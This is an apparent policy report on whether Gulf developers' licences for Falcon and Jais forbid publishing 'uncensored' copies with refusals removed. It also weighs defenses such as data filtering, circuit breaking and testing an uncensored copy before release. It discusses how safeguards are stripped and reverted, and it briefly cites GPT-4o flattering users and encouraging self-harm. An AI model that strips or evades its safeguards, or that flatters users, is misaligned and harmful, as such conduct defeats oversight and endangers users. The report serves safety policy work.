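### What the acceptable use policy forbids

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) for Falcon 180B and TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 contain the same four prohibitions. Users agree not to use the model, or any derivative of it:

- in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation
- to exploit or harm, or try to exploit or harm, "minors and/or living beings in any way"
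- to generate or spread "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others"
- to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others

Some of this is very broad. Taken literally, the rule about living beings would stop a pest control company from asking Falcon how to get rid of rats. But all four rules are about what people do with the model, and none mentions refusals, safety training or any other safeguard. Suppressing Falcon 3's refusals and uploading the result therefore doesn't alone break any of them, unless a law that applies to the person doing it forbids it. Using the modified model to run a scam does break the policy, as it would with TII's original.

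Section 5.2 is the part of the licence most likely to forbid uncensored models. It prohibits using the model, a derivative or their output "to create other works for any purpose which conflicts with the Acceptable Use Policy". An altered Falcon is arguably one of these "other works", so whether the section forbids it depends largely on whose purpose counts.

If the purpose that counts is the maker's own, most uncensored models are allowed. People who remove refusals because they do research, write crime novels or find refusals annoying don't plan to do anything the policy forbids. TII could argue instead that the purpose is whatever the model is for. An uncensored model differs from the original by answering requests the original would decline, and many of those requests are for help with things the policy forbids.

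I find nothing in the wording that favors TII's side of this.

The policy lists acts such as harassment, and a model that would help with harassment if asked hasn't necessarily been used for it. TII's own unaltered Falcon3-3B-Instruct also failed to refuse 19 of 100 harmful requests in Portuguese in ChiKoi7's test. TII could say that it didn't intend those answers, whereas the maker of an uncensored model does, but intending the answers is not the same as intending the harm.

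A version of Falcon 3 advertised for phishing would conflict with the policy regardless of whose purpose counts, but Huihui-ai gives no purpose on its Falcon pages beyond removing refusals.

### TII can change the policy

The copyright permission in TII's licences is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but subject to conditions. One condition is that users follow the latest version of the acceptable use policy, which TII may update. TII doesn't promise to notify anyone of changes and advises users to monitor the web page.

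Soon after Falcon 180B came out, a Hugging Face user, wrh00, asked whether this let TII revoke the licence for any reason and without warning. The thread, *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, contains no answer from TII.

TII can't simply cancel one person's permission, but it can add a rule, and anyone who then breaks that rule no longer meets the licence's conditions. In theory, TII could add a fifth prohibition at any time, against publishing versions with the safeguards removed, and apply it to models that people downloaded years ago.

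If TII added a ban on uncensored derivatives to its use policy, the ban might not hold up in court. The policy is supposed to govern use, and another part of the licence expressly allows people to make and distribute derivatives, so the ban would look out of place there. A judge might also be reluctant to let TII change an irrevocable permission after people had relied on it. An upload made before the ban could hardly have been a breach at the time, although TII might argue that leaving the file online counts as continuing to distribute it.

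TII shows no sign of wanting to try this. Its prohibitions for Falcon 3 are identical to those it wrote 15 months earlier for Falcon 180B, apart from the names of the models and licences. A new rule would also not apply to Hartford's models, because Apache 2.0 has no policy to update.

### Checking one uncensored Falcon 3 against the licence

TII's licence allows people to publish a version of Falcon 3 with its refusals removed if they meet certain conditions. huihui-ai's page for its 7B version meets some of them.

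| Condition in the December 2024 licence | What the page has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Give recipients a copy of the licence | A link to TII's terms | Not by the page alone |
| Put prominent notices on changed files | A statement that this is an uncensored version of TII's model | In spirit |
| Include TII's use restrictions as enforceable terms | TII's licence, named and linked as the model's licence | Probably |
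| Credit TII in a set form of words | The name of TII's original model, but not the set words | No |

huihui-ai provided a link to the licence, which isn't a copy, though it could have put the full text among the model's files. TII would be in a weak position to complain. *Create LICENSE.txt*, by nilabhra, added a licence file to TII's own Falcon 2 repository that contained only a link to a staging site, which is normally used to test pages before they go public.

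The notice about changes is supposed to be on the altered files themselves. But those files are mostly numbers, and nobody who reads the page could mistake the model for TII's original. The page doesn't mention the acceptable use policy or its restrictions, but huihui-ai arguably passes on everything in TII's licence by naming it as the model's licence.

The missing credit is the clearest breach. Any public statement about a derivative must prominently say that the derivative is "built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". NVIDIA's page for its optimized version of the same model, *falcon3-7b-instruct*, includes the sentence.

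Huihui-ai could fix all of this in a few minutes by adding one sentence and a copy of the licence. The model would then comply with the licence, but it would still answer harmful requests as readily as before. The credit rule is rather awkward for TII because it makes people who publish uncensored Falcons advertise the institute's involvement. They can ask TII for different wording, but the licence has no clause that lets TII ask them to leave its name out.

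The Apache 2.0 label on Darkc0de's further-trained version of the 10B model is a more serious problem. TII's licence lets makers put different terms on their own changes, but they must still pass on its use restrictions, which Apache 2.0 doesn't include. A company that trusted the label would wrongly conclude that it could use the model for anything.

### Stricter rules for TII's own app

TII does forbid bypassing safeguards when it runs the model itself. Under its terms for the Falcon mobile app, which took effect on November 3, 2025, users may not "attempt to bypass safety systems or access controls" or generate harmful, obscene or hateful content. TII can suspend an account without notice, and UAE law governs any dispute.

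The app's terms incorporate TII's other Falcon terms, but the licences for the weights don't incorporate the app's terms. Someone who uses a clever prompt to get around the app's restrictions therefore breaks TII's rules and could lose their account, but removing the refusals from a downloaded Falcon 3 breaks no such rule, even though it is far more thorough.

The difference makes sense, because TII can see what happens in its app and enforce the rule there. But it weakens the argument that the licences implicitly ban removing safeguards, since TII is evidently able to write an explicit ban. TII released Falcon-H1R only two months after the app's terms took effect, so if that model has the December 2024 licence, TII had suitable wording available and chose not to use it.

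### The "prohibited" uses of Jais

The page for Inception's Jais-13b-chat gives the licence as Apache 2.0, then says it is "prohibited" to use the model in any way that violates applicable laws or regulations. Its examples include hate speech, misinformation, handling confidential information, and making medical or legal decisions without human oversight. The 2024 model card on Hugging Face has nearly the same text.

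Ignoring this list probably doesn't breach the licence. Apache 2.0 permission doesn't depend on what people use the model for, and the page refers readers to that licence for the limits on what they may do. Inception could add rules through a separate contract, but a contract normally requires agreement, and downloading a file from a page that shows the list is weak evidence of agreement.

The list could help Inception show that it had warned users if somebody blamed the company for misuse of the model. But unlawful uses are unlawful anyway, and the other items are closer to advice. No item concerns removing refusals, and the page even suggests further training as a commercial use of the model.

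Jais 2 also has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to the page for the 70B version and Inception's page for the 8B version. Both pages list "inappropriate" uses but no longer call any of them prohibited, which describes their legal force more accurately.

People who want the files for the 70B version must log in and accept conditions that the public page doesn't show. If those conditions include rules about use, accepting them would be a real agreement, but it would bind the people who accepted and not someone who later got a copy from one of them.

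### Inception's 2024 terms

Inception's *Terms of Use* (2024) for Jais took effect on August 6, 2024, the day after the company announced its 70B model and 20 others. The terms forbid "bypassing any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". If this applied to the weights, it would be the only explicit rule against removing refusals in either family's terms.

Some evidence supports that view. By their own wording, the terms are a licence based partly on Apache 2.0 and override it wherever the two conflict. They also cover Jais services reached through its Hugging Face page, and Inception's *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI Models* (2024) had just told people to download the models there.

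However, most of the text makes sense only for a chatbot that Inception runs. It covers the prompts that users submit and lets Inception suspend or withdraw Jais, which Inception can't do with a copy on somebody else's computer. One clause forbids "Modifying, copying, leasing or selling any of our Services". Applied to the weights, it would forbid most of what people download an open-weight model to do, and contradict the model card's promise of a "full open source license". The clause is still in square brackets, perhaps because the lawyers hadn't decided whether to keep it.

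The chatbot reading is much more convincing. Even if Inception meant these terms to cover the weights as well, it offers the weights under Apache 2.0 on model cards that don't mention the terms, so a downloader might never have seen them. Inception had also released its first Jais models a year earlier, and the people who downloaded those already had permission.

### Whether Meta's terms still apply to some Jais models

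Inception made the Jais-adapted models by training Meta's Llama 2 further, which creates a different licensing problem. The model card on Hugging Face lists Llama 2 as the base but gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and omits Meta's terms. OSAI Index's *Jais*, an entry in a project that rates the openness of AI models, records both the Llama 2 base and the Apache label for the 70B chat model.

Llama 2 is released under Meta's own licence, not Apache. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include a copy of Meta's agreement, and users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Inception can license its own work on more generous terms, but it can't waive Meta's rights. Unless the two companies made a separate arrangement, Meta's terms probably still apply to these models, despite their Apache label.

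They also retain much of Meta's work. Inception trained the 7B version on 39 billion tokens, whereas Meta had trained the original on about 2 trillion.

Meta's policy for Llama 2 is much more detailed than TII's, but it lists forbidden uses and has no rule against removing safeguards. Meta added such a rule for later models, including Llama 3.3. So releasing an uncensored Jais-adapted model would not in itself break Meta's terms, though releasing it without a copy of the agreement could.

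Meta's later rule hasn't stopped people from uncensoring Llama 3.3, and Llama remains the most common Western starting point for uncensored models. This doesn't show that such rules are useless, because Llama is so popular that it would have many uncensored versions under almost any licence, and some of them come from older models that predate the rule. Nobody knows how many more there would be without it. The rule also gives Meta a straightforward reason to object to a particular model, and TII has no equivalent.

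### What TII or Inception could do about a breach

If TII took action over huihui-ai's missing credit, it could argue that its permission is subject to conditions, so publishing a derivative without meeting them infringes its copyright. That argument could support a takedown notice or a lawsuit to stop the distribution.

A court might instead see the credit as a promise that huihui-ai had broken, and compensate TII for any losses. But TII gives Falcon 3 away, so it would struggle to show it had lost money. It would have had a better case over unpaid royalties under the first licence or unauthorized hosting of Falcon 180B, since it could have charged for both.

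TII's licences also don't specify which country's law applies or which courts should hear a dispute. Inception's 2024 terms specify English law and the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone. Neither provision would help much against an anonymous account, because the developer would first have to find out who ran it and where they lived.

It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all. Copyright generally covers creative work by people, and the training software set Falcon's billions of weights automatically. But TII's staff made many choices about the data and design, and a weights file is somewhat like compiled software, which copyright does protect. TII's licences treat the two alike, but a licence can't give weights copyright protection that the law doesn't.

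Without copyright, TII's conditions would be only a contract with the people who accepted them, including anyone who clicked to accept the licence for Falcon 180B. TII would find it much harder to enforce its terms against someone who got a compressed Falcon 3 from a stranger's page and never dealt with TII. Doubt about copyright would also weaken Meta's claim over the Jais-adapted models.

Trademarks are a separate issue. TII's licences let people use its names to say where a model came from, but not to present an altered model as an official release. TII could therefore object to a misleading name, but it would have little reason to object if the model's page plainly described it as somebody else's uncensored version of Falcon.

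There is no known lawsuit or public complaint by TII or Inception over a derivative's licence, though either may have complained privately. Companies probably take the licences more seriously than individuals do, because they have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them. NVIDIA, for example, included the sentence that huihui-ai left out. But most known publishers of uncensored Falcons are hobbyists using account names, who have much less to fear from breaching a licence.

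## What Gulf developers can choose when they release a model

A developer has the most control over uncensored versions of its model before it publishes the weights. Until then, it can change what the model learns, withhold some versions, or keep the model on its own servers. Each option gives the UAE less of what it wants from openness.

### What the UAE gains from open weights

One benefit of releasing a model openly is a better reputation for the developer. Eric Xing, who founded MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), said the goal of K2 Horizon was to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like". Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) describes the launch as part of the UAE's push to become a global AI hub.

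Some outside evidence suggests that this works. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), a post about IFM's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, the model tied for first place on an openness index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. MBZUAI also calls it the strongest fully open reasoning model, a category that excludes most competing models.

Adoption is harder to show. IFM's Hugging Face page for the model, *K2 Think V2*, listed 1,008 downloads in a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million a month for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

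Officials also talk about independence. In a press release with its partners, MBZUAI (2026) called K2 Think V2 a major milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". The technical post calls the model "100% sovereign", although it also mentions science questions taken from Nemotron, a dataset made by the American company Nvidia. But the UAE would be just as independent if it kept the weights private. Publishing them gives some of that independence to everyone else. For example, a bank in Oman that can't send its records abroad can't use a chatbot hosted in Abu Dhabi to process them, but it can run Jais on its own machines.

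These are mostly the makers' own reasons, and institutions rarely advertise their less flattering ones.

### What is open in late 2026

| Developer | Downloadable | Hosted only | Rule against removing safeguards from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Most Falcon models, including many base models | Falcon-Emirati, as far as is known | None in its licences |
| Inception and MBZUAI (Jais) | Jais 1 and 2, and reportedly Jais 3 | None known | None that clearly applies |
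| IFM | K2 Think V2, K2 Horizon | None known | None on the model pages |
| Humain | A 7B version of ALLaM (2025) | A 34B version of ALLaM (2025) | Not established |

Humain is a Saudi state-backed company, and ALLaM is its Arabic model. The table gives its position in 2025, which may have changed since.

IFM's terms for K2 Think V2 forbid illegal or harmful uses and make users solely responsible for what they do, but don't mention safeguards. The page for a compressed version of K2 Horizon's flagship model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, has 18 benchmark results, none about safety, and no use policy. The page for a smaller model, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, is similar. IFM may have published safety results elsewhere, but the flagship's page has less safety information than the page for K2 Think V2, a weaker model, had seven months earlier.

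Nobody searched specifically for a policy on modified models at TII, Inception or Humain, so one of them may have published one.

### Licence clauses and access gates

TII could forbid people to remove safeguards, as Meta did. This would at least give TII clear grounds to ask for a takedown.

A ban on removing refusals would also apply to safety researchers who need altered models for their tests. Banning only the publication of altered copies would still allow private testing.

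For Jais and K2 Horizon the change would be bigger, because Apache 2.0 has no such rule. OpenAI has tried a compromise. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that those models come under both Apache 2.0 and a separate usage policy. That policy may not bind people who never agreed to it, which is the problem Inception already has with its 2024 terms.

An access gate has a similar weakness because it controls only the first download. It is more useful before a public release, when a developer wants to share the weights with a few testers it knows. After release, a gate mostly inconveniences students and researchers, so it isn't worth using for a model with a thousand downloads a month.

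### Publishing fewer models, or smaller ones

The makers of Jais 2 published only chat models. This rules out Hartford's method, which starts from a base model, but people can still suppress the chat models' refusals. It also means that anyone who wanted a clean Arabic base model to build on can't use Jais 2.

IFM, by contrast, says it has released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so that researchers can study how the model's abilities change. It says this on the page for its compressed 7-billion-parameter model, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*. Any copy saved before safety training has few refusals to remove, so a developer that wants to be fully open in IFM's sense has to release versions that never learned to refuse.

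A developer could instead release only its smaller models. TII has in effect done this since Falcon 180B, though probably because of cost. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models, which gives this approach some support.

But size is a poor guide to ability across model generations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model uses the command line, IFM reports 58.6% for its 36-billion-parameter model and 53.9% for Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. A rule against releasing models above 40 billion parameters would have allowed the stronger one. A developer that wants a limit should base it on measured ability.

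### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering means removing dangerous text from the training data. Someone can still suppress the model's refusals, but the model won't have learned what it needs to answer correctly. In the earlier formula for dangerous capability, safety training lowers compliance, while filtering lowers accuracy, which is much harder for a downloader to raise.

The main evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied how much biology relevant to weapons was in the data. The filter worked in up to two stages:

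- Software checked each document against a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main dataset, stayed in.
- A small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which were harmless enough to keep.

The strictest version didn't use the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main dataset and 9.4% of those in the final phase of training. A gentler version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents in that phase.

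The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biothreat-related text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,500 books. Other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

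That result is impressive, but it has limits. The models were small and had no chat training. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on a four-choice biology test, where guessing gets 25%, so filtering had limited knowledge to remove. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. No defense in the study withstood an attack that combined extra training with supplied documents.

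Filtering also doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss in which it was ineffective, and they suspect that the filter's details matter a great deal.

### What filtering would cost a Gulf developer

Filtering the training data would take little computing time. O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The *Jais 2* training data is about 2.2 trillion tokens, four times as much, so the same filter would take about six days on the same processors.

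Arabic text would be harder to filter than English. The Jais team used more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic, and a filter built for English would miss most of the dangerous material in it. A developer would have to remake the term list in Arabic and find experts to label examples for the classifier. Detailed writing on weapons biology is probably much rarer in Arabic than in English, which helps, but the team would have to check.

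Developers also have to filter training data before they train the base model. Inception couldn't have done this for Jais 3, because its base model, K2 Horizon, had already learned whatever was in IFM's data. It also couldn't have filtered the original training data for the Jais models adapted from Llama 2. For the current generation of Jais, IFM effectively decided whether to filter.

IFM has an advantage here because it is committed to publishing its training data, so outsiders could check what a filter had missed. Most developers who say they have filtered their data expect others to trust them. For its flagship model, IFM still says it will release the data and training code.

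### Hacking may be harder to filter out

Weapons biology may be an easier case for filtering than most. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question how far filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as with attacking and defending computer systems.

Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, because a model that can find bugs to fix can often find bugs to exploit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses coding as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the same skill is valuable to legitimate customers. A developer that filtered out everything useful to a hacker would probably produce a model that was bad at programming.

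### Why filtering doesn't suit political limits

Filtering for political and social topics too would probably fail, though the makers of Jais 2 might be tempted to try it because much of the model's safety data concerns those topics.

To help with weapons biology, a model needs a lot of connected technical knowledge. Most of that knowledge sits in a small share of documents, and a user who lacks it can't easily supply it. Political caution, by contrast, is about how a model discusses things everyone knows. A model needs no secret information to write a poem against a government, and if it lacks a fact about a border dispute, the user can put that fact in the prompt.

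Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from recent research that filtering out whole areas of science can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or refusing harmful requests, does not.

Removing politically sensitive subjects from the training data would also make the model much less useful. Revolutions, labor migration and territorial disputes appear throughout a century of Arabic news and history. A version of Jais trained without text about them could answer very few questions about the region it is supposed to represent, and someone could still get it to insult a minister.

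### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful request before it can form a useful answer. Developers can also use unlearning methods to try to erase dangerous knowledge the model has already acquired.

Methods for making a model's safeguards hard to remove have not held up well so far. Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues think these methods can at best make harmful changes sufficiently difficult, because enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

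Circuit breaking complements filtering by giving some protection when a user supplies the dangerous information, a case where filtering alone fails. A Gulf developer with a small safety team would still do better to start with filtering, which is simpler and has lasted longer under attack.

### Testing the model with its refusals removed

Before publishing a model, a developer can make its own uncensored copy and test it to learn what the released model could do once others remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues list such tests among the main unsolved problems in open-weight safety, because testers have to guess how much effort a determined person would make.

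MBZUAI tested K2 Think V2 before release, but describes no test of this kind. It reports, for example, that the model refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits (code that attacks a flaw in software). That figure is useful for judging the ordinary model, but an uncensored version wouldn't refuse, and the figure doesn't show how good its exploits would be.

A test also needs a result that would stop the release. MBZUAI rated K2 Think V2 in four areas of safety. The model scored 83% in the area covering privacy and physical safety, and MBZUAI labeled the risk "Critical" but then published the model anyway. MBZUAI may have had good reasons to publish, but it is hard to see the purpose of a "Critical" rating that doesn't affect the release.

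TII and Inception's parent company, G42, already promised to set limits of this kind when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agree to define thresholds for severe risks and not to release a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments cover only the most capable models, so TII and G42 could fairly argue that Falcon-H1 and Jais 2 aren't covered. That would be harder to argue for a model that IFM advertises as competitive with closed frontier models, but MBZUAI didn't sign the commitments.

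A Gulf developer could reasonably decide whether to release a model by comparing an uncensored copy of it with the best uncensored models that people can already download, in Arabic as well as English. If the copy is no better at anything dangerous, releasing the model adds little risk.

### Hosting the model instead

Keeping the weights private is the only option that reliably prevents uncensored copies, barring theft. It also lets the developer fix mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b because users keep the copies they have downloaded.

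TII has used this option for its most local models, first Falcon Arabic and now, it seems, Falcon-Emirati. It hasn't said that safety is the reason.

Offering a model only as a hosted service gives up most of the benefits of openness. Researchers can't examine the model, and companies can't run it on private data. A ministry in Cairo that uses a model hosted in Abu Dhabi also depends on a foreign supplier, much as it would with one hosted in California.

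A staged release keeps more of the benefit. The developer hosts the model first, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later if it finds nothing alarming.

MBZUAI (2025) and its partners announced Jais 2's chat app and downloadable weights together. They also said that the model's safety relies partly on continuous feedback from users. That feedback can improve the app but not the copies people have already downloaded. Launching the app even a month earlier would have let the team use some of the feedback before releasing the weights.

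### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers Gulf developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe, even for free. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

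Most Gulf models are well below that threshold. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, which gives about 9 × 10²³ operations for Jais 2 70B, less than a tenth of the threshold. K2 Horizon's flagship uses 23 billion parameters at a time, so IFM would have needed to train it on about 72 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

A model can lose the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence for particular uses. Falcon 180B's hosting clause would probably disqualify it on the second ground. The guidelines seem to allow narrow, proportionate safety terms, but TII's ban on harming "living beings in any way" is broad. A clause against publishing uncensored copies might or might not be allowed,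 depending on how TII worded it. Since TII already documents its models fairly thoroughly, losing the exemption would be only a minor inconvenience.

Under the Commission's guideline, people who modify a model take on its maker's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that the original training took. Suppressing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so these rules put almost no burden on someone like huihui-ai.

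Gulf law deals more with what people publish. The UAE's 2021 law on rumors and cybercrime (Federal Decree-Law No. 34) makes it an offense to create or modify a bot in order to spread false information in the country. Saudi Arabia's 2007 Anti-Cyber Crime Law punishes people who produce material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. Both could apply to someone who uses an uncensored model in these ways. It is much less clear whether they could apply to someone who merely uploads one, and that uncertainty might deter a hobbyist in Dubai or Riyadh. This could be another reason no uncensored Jais has turned up, though that is speculation.

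### Whether modest models need any of this

One view is that uncensored copies are a minor drawback of releasing models like these openly, and IFM's own figures support it. The Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 beats K2 Horizon's flagship on 14 of the 17 tests for which IFM gives both scores. An uncensored version of the newer GLM-5.3 is already on Hugging Face. Falcon and Jais 2 are weaker than K2 Horizon, so anyone who wants dangerous technical help has better free options. If TII or Inception gave up open weights to prevent uncensored copies, it would lose a lot while protecting almost nobody.

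The opposing view is that Gulf developers are forming habits now that they will apply to much stronger models. Their models are improving fast. K2 Think V2 scored 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, in January 2026, and K2 Horizon's flagship scored 32.0% in September. After a few more gains of that size, IFM could have the strongest open-weight model, and it could no longer say that a better one was already available.

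The argument from habit is weaker for some options than for others, because developers can tighten a licence, add a gate or delay the weights whenever they like. TII wrote stricter terms for Falcon 180B less than four months after it had made Falcon 40B almost unrestricted. Releasing Falcon 3 freely doesn't commit TII to releasing Falcon 6 the same way.

Filtering and testing are different because they take practice. A team has to build an Arabic filter and find out what it misses, and it can't add the filter after a months-long training run. It also has to learn how to test an uncensored copy before the result matters. Both are cheap, and neither stops banks or universities from downloading the model. They would be worth doing even if the first view is right about every model the Gulf has released so far.
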